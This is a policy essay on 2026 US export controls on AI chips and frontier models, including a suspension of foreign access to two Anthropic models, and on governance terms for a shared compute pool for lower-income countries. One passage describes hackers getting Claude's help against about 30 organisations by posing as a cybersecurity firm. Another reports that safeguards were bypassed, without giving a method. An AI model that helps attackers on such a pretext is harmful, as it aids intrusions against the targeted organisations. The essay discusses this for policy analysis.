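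The new rule came on 19 November 2026. It formally repealed most of the Diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It replaces worldwide caps with an extension of licensing to five more countries with a high risk of diversion, including Indonesia and Brazil. American companies in those countries are exempt, so an Indonesian company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Indonesia can import without one. This favours hosted access over local ownership, much as the Diffusion rule did.

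The November rule also covers remote use. Since 2009 the department had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A development bank's pool of 1,000 H100s could exceed this limit by renting most of its capacity to one such company. Data centres that already serve these customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

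### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners, on 9 June 2026. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down worldwide.

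Even a passport check at sign-up might not have been enough. Many people use a model through other software, such as a sales tool or a programming assistant, and the model's provider may know only which company sent the request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order also departed from the department's earlier position that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they couldn't download it.

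The US government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that they could do the same things. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US government could not order withdrawn.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, after Lutnick determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. When Anthropic announced this, it was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to more partners, including foreign ones, in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Members of the public abroad could therefore expect Fable 5 within a day, while vetted foreign security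 teams had no date for regaining Mythos 5, the version made for their work.

### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order, as reported in *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (ANI, 2026). He wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had reported the problem, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. When Amodei refused, Sacks said, the government "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks also found it odd that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon but described a way past its safeguards as minor. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness".

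Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. It said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that if models were always withdrawn over such narrow flaws, no developer could release new ones. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testers later agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong both before and after the fix. Outsiders can't fully settle the dispute without the evidence the government had. A short pause to investigate would have been easy to defend, since nobody could be sure on the first day that the flaw was as small as it later seemed.

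None of this explains why the order singled out foreigners, since an American could have used the same trick. Sacks's account suggests that the order was mainly meant to make Anthropic act. Export law may have been the easiest way to do that, because an executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing of new models.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a different reason from an administration official, who said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its national security systems. That would justify keeping a powerful hacking tool from foreign attackers for a while. But serious flaws in open-source software took two weeks to patch on average, so 18 days was enough for about one round of repairs. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the Americans who might have used it to find those flaws, though they could presumably still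 use the older Mythos Preview.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the order did little for security because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. GPT-5.5 had taken over the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step test network in one of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Cody compares the order to American attempts in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which failed because anyone could copy the mathematics. The comparison is only partly right, because Fable 5 never left the servers that ran it and Anthropic could switch it off for everyone, which nobody could have done with published code. The order was weak because foreigners had good substitutes and because Fable 5's safeguards already blocked most of what an attacker would have wanted from it. The strongest hacking abilities the order withheld were those of Mythos 5, and the foreigners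 who lost access to them were mostly vetted defenders.

Substitutes will probably undermine future orders faster. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models how the cost of reproducing an ability falls after one developer has shown it is possible. As the cost falls, more people find the ability worth acquiring, and the gap widens between those who want it and those the authorities will allow to have it.

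### The limit on GPT-5.6

While the order was still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 companies took part in the preview. OpenAI complied but said this wasn't how it preferred to release models. After further government tests, it announced that the public would get GPT-5.6 on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began.

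A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that the Commerce Department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A foreign bank choosing a supplier couldn't tell whether the United States licensed new models. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, called the policy ad hoc and transactional. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports his complaint that the bureau that stopped Fable also had a permissive policy on selling advanced chips to China.

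### Is nationality a good measure of risk?

A chip buyer's country is some guide to the risk of smuggling, because smugglers need places where customs checks are weak or where Chinese companies already rent space. The five countries in the November rule were chosen on that basis. The Diffusion tiers were much cruder: they put Switzerland in the same group as Yemen and left Poland and the Baltic states, among America's most loyal allies, out of the top tier, possibly because Washington doubted their ability to police re-exports.

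For a hosted model, nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse it. Suppose again that a million people use a model and 100 of them want help with a serious attack. Suppose also that 700,000 of the users are foreign, and that foreigners make up 90 of the 100 attackers. A foreign user is then nearly four times as likely as an American to be an attacker, which sounds like a good reason to exclude foreigners. But only one foreign user in about 7,800 is an attacker:

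| | Attackers blocked | Honest users blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on foreigners | 90 of 100 | 699,910 |
| Safety classifier with a narrow margin | 99 of 100 | 9,999 |

In the table's invented numbers, the ban stops fewer attackers and blocks 70 times as many honest people, though a ban could also stop a foreigner who had found a way past the classifier. But the table makes the ban look better than it is, because it assumes that attackers are honest about where they come from. Cody recalls that in 2025, hackers whom Anthropic believed to be backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but the hackers got Claude's help by posing as a cybersecurity company testing its clients' defences.

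A user's country matters more when its government is the one likely to misuse AI, as with surveillance or a secret weapons programme. That is a reason to restrict particular governments and the organisations that work for them. The June order instead applied equally to a Canadian nurse, a Russian intelligence officer and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

Researchers can't tell from the order whether a longer ban would have prevented attacks. Nobody has published evidence that the order stopped one. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few attackers or honest businesses could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's other models remained available throughout. Because Anthropic shut out Americans as well, researchers also can't compare people who lost access with people who kept it.

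### How other governments responded

The order cut off foreign organisations that had gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing less than two weeks earlier. In a Carnegie Endowment study, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the episode showed how easily Washington can shut most other countries out of frontier AI. They find that foreign governments are scrambling to respond, though many have yet to take serious action.

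Some governments want national models, and others hope to pool their money to build frontier models. Both ideas predate the order. The Emirates released Falcon 180B in 2023, and India approved its national AI programme in 2024. The order strengthened the case for having a model that no foreign official can switch off, but it did not reduce the cost of building one.

According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the right choice depends on how fast AI improves and on what they call the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If the gap stays at a few months, a country can adapt an open-weight model and lose little when the United States cuts it off. If the gap grows, losing access would do much more harm, but a modest national model would also be a poorer substitute. In that case, they expect the United States to have the means and the motive to restrict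 its best systems far more severely than it did in June.

Chinese suppliers are an obvious alternative, and Z.ai advertised its open model as one within days of the order. It is harder to show that governments switched because of the order. China's AI cooperation organisation opened in July, but China had proposed it a year earlier. African developers were already choosing Chinese models for their price and adaptability. The order may have reinforced such choices more than it caused them, and five months is too short for most governments to draw up a new policy, let alone fund it. A country that switches to Chinese models also stays dependent unless it holds the weights and has somewhere to run them, since China's government could restrict a hosted service too.

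Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the most promising strategy for other countries is to gain leverage by supplying something the American AI industry needs and can't easily get elsewhere. They think this would help in almost any future, especially one where AI threatens a country's economy or standing. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC, the result of a bet on semiconductors in the 1980s. Malaysia tests and packages a sizeable share of the world's chips, which also gives it leverage. Most low-income countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

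## On what terms could lower-income countries accept these controls?

Controls on shared AI won't last long without the recipients' consent, because a country that dislikes one supplier's terms can look for another or download an open-weight model. Many objections to the controls come from people who want AI to be safe but distrust those who would enforce the rules.

### A supplier who can leave

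In June 2026, an American order quickly cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. Researchers had been warning about this kind of dependence for some time. A Brookings essay on AI safety in Africa points out that developers alone decide what to share and with whom, which leaves African researchers dependent on foreign companies and those companies' governments. Sienka Dounia, an AI safety researcher interviewed for the essay, described being met with scepticism just for requesting access to models. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto et al., 2026), a paper by researchers from several countries including Brazil, India and South Africa, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible".

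A supplier can gain from this dependence without cutting off anyone's access. Suppose a finance ministry has spent two years building its tax checks around one hosted model. If the supplier hinted that it was reviewing the licence, the country might change its vote at the UN or its choice of telephone equipment. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main problems with benefit sharing, and note that a supplier with geopolitical aims may see it as an advantage.

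Suppliers can reply that hosted models are safer than downloaded ones because a provider can withdraw them. But stopping misuse doesn't require the power to withdraw a model for any reason, so a contract could list the permitted grounds. Bioni and colleagues want the G7 countries to go further and guarantee access through binding rights, continuity clauses and jointly governed infrastructure. A guarantee from a government would be more dependable than one from a company, because a company has to obey its government's orders even if that means breaking its contracts.

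Some countries can bargain for better terms. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that India, as OpenAI's second-largest market, could demand access to frontier models and the means to develop its own. Malawi couldn't do this alone, but a group of neighbouring countries buying together might be able to.

### Safety or a head start?

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to pace the development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Many states made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

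Lower-income countries have good reasons to be suspicious of these controls. The leading companies built their models without asking other countries' permission, and they profit if nobody catches up. In its AI Diffusion rule, the United States exempted only high-income allies. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) notes that some safety research also makes models more capable, and that some safety measures work only with capable models. A leading country could therefore refuse to share even its safety research and present the refusal as a precaution.

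The main reply is that harm from AI can cross borders, so every country has an interest in controls. A virus released in one country can spread to others, and a hacker in Europe can rob a bank in Lagos. People outside the leading countries make this argument too. The Brookings essay describes African countries as particularly vulnerable to harm from AI. Irma Argüello, of the Argentine security organisation NPSGlobal, calls the release of a model's weights "a point of no return" unless enforceable international measures are in place (Argüello (2025), in *Toward a Dual-Risk Framework for AI Governance*).

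This reply justifies some controls but not all of them. Kenya has a strong interest in preventing people from ordering dangerous DNA, wherever they live. It has much less interest in a cap on its own chip imports, which would do little to prevent an epidemic. One way to tell whether a rule is for safety or protects the supplier's lead is to check whether the supplier also applies it at home. A national cap on chips fails this test because the supplier does not cap its own supply, while a safety classifier on a public model passes because it blocks the same requests in Ohio as in Accra.

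### Monitoring inside the chips

The fullest case against controls built into hardware comes from T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency in 2024. Its policy brief asks G20 governments to prohibit remote monitoring and shutdown of computing clusters unless the countries concerned agree. It argues that no country would accept a foreign government having the power to switch off its AI systems, and that such a power would push each country or region to build its own computing industry, at great expense and usually without success. It also objects to governments watching what individuals do with their own machines, an objection that applies to a recipient's government as much as to a supplier's.

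The brief allows one exception, for a narrow and very dangerous activity such as developing lethal autonomous weapons. Countries could agree to remote controls on it, and verification might increase trust between them.

Monitoring and shutdown are separate powers, so a recipient could accept one without the other. A timed location check, for example, can't turn a chip off. For a small pool of chips, the recipient could avoid location checks too by allowing surprise inspections. It could also ask that the same inspectors visit comparable data centres in the supplier's country.

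On misuse, the brief replies that a closed and concentrated supply of compute makes beneficial uses more expensive without preventing harm. This is largely right for small amounts of compute, which criminals can rent anyway, but less convincing for a shipment of 100,000 chips.

### Who writes the rules?

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, examined seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were parties to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, were parties to none. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asks that they have an equal voice in AI policy and a substantive part in setting safety approaches and the methods for testing models.

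The UN replies that this has begun to change. When the Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said it gave "every country a seat at the table", according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Delegations came from 163 countries. But the Global Network Initiative reports that participants at a side event that week criticized UN processes for not showing how outside contributions affect the outcome, and for offering affected communities symbolic inclusion more than real influence.

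For lower-income countries, testing models may be a more practical way to gain influence than making speeches. Developers test their models mostly in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hausa. The Brookings essay recommends that African researchers set up organisations with common testing standards and offer developers their expertise in return for access to models. The researchers would learn about the models and developers would have a reason to listen to them, although developers could still ignore their findings.

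### The Oxford framework

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a single plan for access and safety. It defines benefit sharing as giving countries fair access to what AI makes possible, and a fair share of its gains, "under conditions of safety". This makes safety part of the definition, whereas many earlier proposals treated it as a limit on sharing. The framework has three pillars: redistributing the money that AI earns; transferring technology and building countries' capacity to use it; and non-proliferation, or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. It also sets out what recipient states need in place before they can use what they receive.

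Redistribution conflicts least with non-proliferation. A share of AI profits paid into a country's health budget, for example, doesn't give anyone a new way to attack a network. But it leaves the country as dependent on foreign AI as before, so it doesn't answer the objections about dependence and voice.

Technology transfer does address dependence, but it conflicts with non-proliferation. The two are easiest to reconcile when dangerous knowledge can be separated from the rest. For example, a supplier can teach a hospital's engineers to adapt a model for reading X-rays without teaching them anything about biological viruses. Hacking is harder to separate, because courses in secure programming and in breaking into software cover much of the same material. In such cases the supplier has to vet the people it teaches instead of withholding the dangerous knowledge.

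The third pillar needs an agreed list of dangerous capabilities, and whoever writes that list will decide how much the other two pillars are worth. If it covers only help with mass-casualty weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, most of what universities and ministries want falls outside it. If it grows to include any model near the frontier, the framework becomes another way to protect a lead. This is one reason for recipients to insist on helping to write it. *Voice and Access in AI*, a 2024 paper by some of the same researchers, likewise combines safety assurance, a role for these countries in decisions, and efforts to align their interests with those of the leading states.

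The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) draws on a September 2025 workshop to turn the approach into proposals for the New Delhi summit of February 2026. India would create a public infrastructure for AI, much as it did for digital payments. It could use its state-funded supercomputers to host multilingual models, give computing credits to partner countries and train their officials and developers. Owners of patents on important AI techniques could pool them so that others could license them cheaply, as drug companies have done with some medicines. Researchers from poorer countries would also lead a review of the benefits and harms AI has already brought there, including biometric surveillance and the exploitation of data labellers.

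The proposals include open-weight models under "responsible licensing". A licence can restrain an identifiable company but does little to restrain an anonymous criminal who has downloaded the model, so this approach is safest for models well behind the frontier. Those are also the models that a school or crop-advice service can most likely afford to run.

### Start with what is safe

Dennis and colleagues recommend that donors who want to reduce poverty begin low-risk sharing at once, while they discuss more ambitious plans. The low-risk sharing would consist of basic digital infrastructure and AI applications that serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, such as better health and less hunger.

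The case for infrastructure is strong because power lines and cheap mobile data would help people who lack them even if every AI project failed. Only about half the people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and fewer than 13% in Burundi, South Sudan and the Central African Republic used the internet, according to figures collected by Brookings. Better infrastructure would give almost no help to a would-be attacker, who probably has a connection already. A narrow application that collects no personal data adds similarly little risk.

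However, a programme that starts with low-risk sharing may never go further. Recipients would get useful services but remain customers. In its statement, the South Centre argues that access to AI without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion", and calls for mandatory technology transfer and a Global Fund on AI to help pay for infrastructure. A donor could partly meet this objection by setting out in advance what a country must do to qualify for the next stage, such as passing a security audit of its data centre, and by paying for the audit.

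Dennis and colleagues also mean conditions like this when they suggest tying benefits to compliance with safety rules. Such conditions can be a fair bargain or a form of coercion, depending on whether they relate to the risk of sharing the chips. Requiring a university to lock its server room is related to that risk, but requiring its government to support the supplier in a trade dispute isn't. A demand to remove Chinese network equipment is harder to judge, because it may protect the chips from spies but also removes a commercial rival.

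### What governments have agreed

The Geneva dialogue in July 2026 produced a co-chairs' summary, not a treaty. The summary records emerging agreement that countries need capacity and "not access alone", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It also notes calls for more investment in compute, data and skills, but these are not pledges. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that governments will meet again in New York in May 2027.

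Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the UN process can't impose binding limits on the United States or China, and that technical work among other countries is more promising. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of compatibility between national rules by 2027, which could include common terms, comparable risk categories and shared reporting of incidents. Small countries could benefit a lot from this. A developer in Costa Rica, for example, wouldn't have to pay for a separate safety certificate in every market.

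The New Delhi summit's declaration had more signatories, but its promises were hardly firmer. The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, along with the European Union and the UN's agricultural fund. The endorsers recognise the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible, and they "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which the declaration calls voluntary and non-binding. In diplomacy, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without accepting it. The declaration sets no sum of money, number of chips or deadline for access, and it lacks the commitment to open-weight models that the Oxford group had proposed.

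It also does not limit export restrictions. Four months after endorsing it, the United States cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models without breaking any promise made in New Delhi. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to a similar record in other fields. For example, poorer countries have shared genetic material for research but have usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products, including those for pandemics. A lower-income country that wants dependable access would therefore do better to write the terms into a particular programme.

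### A regional pool, term by term

The pool of 1,000 H100s for West African universities in the earlier example could also be open to ministries. A development bank could pay for it, and five governments could own it through a regional board, with half the chips in Ghana and half in Senegal. Members would also get accounts for hosted models from two foreign companies. Five governments are easier to organise than fifteen. Uppsala University (2026) recommends a similar start for a European partnership, in which a few countries would share costs, access and key decisions before others joined.

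The board first has to decide whom to admit. Anyone at a member university or civilian ministry could use public hosted models with their normal safeguards, which adds little risk. People who want to run their own software on the chips would register a project, a responsible person and a purpose. To use the strongest hacking or virology tools, they would have to pass the provider's own vetting. The board would exclude police, armies and intelligence services, but a national team that responds to cyberattacks could get an account for defending listed government systems. These exclusions protect dissidents but limit sovereignty, because a regional body would decide which of an elected government's departments may use a machine that government partly owns. They would also deny access to police officers who only wanted help with fraud cases.

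Next comes the question of records. A minister may fear that a foreign company will read the country's health data, while a professor who studies corruption may fear the minister. The pool could deal with both by keeping different records in different hands:

| Record | Who holds it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder, project and chip-hours | The pool, for two years | Pool staff and an outside auditor; the public sees totals |
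| Number and location of chips | The pool, for as long as it owns them | The board, the auditor and the chip supplier |
| Text of requests to open-weight models on the pool's chips | The pool, encrypted, for 30 days | The auditor and an appeals panel, and only if both agree |
| Text of requests to hosted models | The foreign provider, under its own rules | The provider |

Ministries would keep patient records on the pool's own chips and use the hosted models for less sensitive work. They would lose some quality, since the open-weight model is likely to be weaker. The board would also need legal protection for its records, like the immunity that development banks have for their archives, to stop local police from demanding them. But that protection would delay police who had a genuine warrant. Because the auditor and the panel must both agree before anyone reads a request, an attacker might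 also finish the attack before they reach agreement.

The pool also needs rules for suspending accounts. Suppose 50,000 people send 20 requests a day each, and the pool's classifier wrongly flags one request in a thousand. That makes 1,000 false alarms a day. Two reviewers who can each check 50 a day would cover only a tenth of them. The board might therefore order a review only when an account is flagged several times in a week, but this would miss a patient attacker who spread the work over many accounts.

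An account would be frozen at once if there were signs that it had been stolen. The board would suspend a whole university or ministry only if chips were missing, the institution refused an inspection, or its leaders had ordered the misuse. A user's nationality, a government's foreign policy and the use of a Chinese model would not be grounds for suspension. A short list of grounds protects members from arbitrary decisions but leaves the board unable to act quickly against a danger nobody foresaw.

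An independent panel has to hear appeals. The member governments could name one judge and the suppliers another, and those two could choose a third. A freeze would end after 14 days unless the panel extended it, so that an honest researcher couldn't lose a year's work while officials delayed. The deadline would sometimes let a guilty user back in because the evidence wasn't ready. Suppliers may also refuse to reveal how they detected the misuse, in case attackers learn from it. The panel could examine such evidence in private, but then the accused user couldn't answer it fully. Even so, this would be an improvement on what happened in June 2026, when Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the flaw behind the American order.

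The panel could restore someone's access to the pool's own chips, but it couldn't make an American company defy an American export order. The members would therefore need another way to guarantee supply. The contract could require a company to give a year's notice before withdrawing for commercial reasons, and to pay a deposit that the members would keep if it left sooner. Two providers would help most if they came from different countries.

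The pool could also keep an open-weight model ready. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on about 19 H100s in compressed form, so three copies would use 57 chips, less than 6% of the pool. Reserving them would cost about $1 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. Electricity might be a bigger worry than export orders, since countries in sub-Saharan Africa average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. Each site would need backup power, which would leave less money for chips.

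These guarantees weaken the supplier's control. If a company withdrew its model from a ministry that was compiling files on journalists, the ministry could move the work to the pool's open-weight model the same day. Only the board could then stop the work, by closing the ministry's account. Soldiers who seized one of the sites could ignore the board too, and without a remote shutdown they would have 500 working chips.
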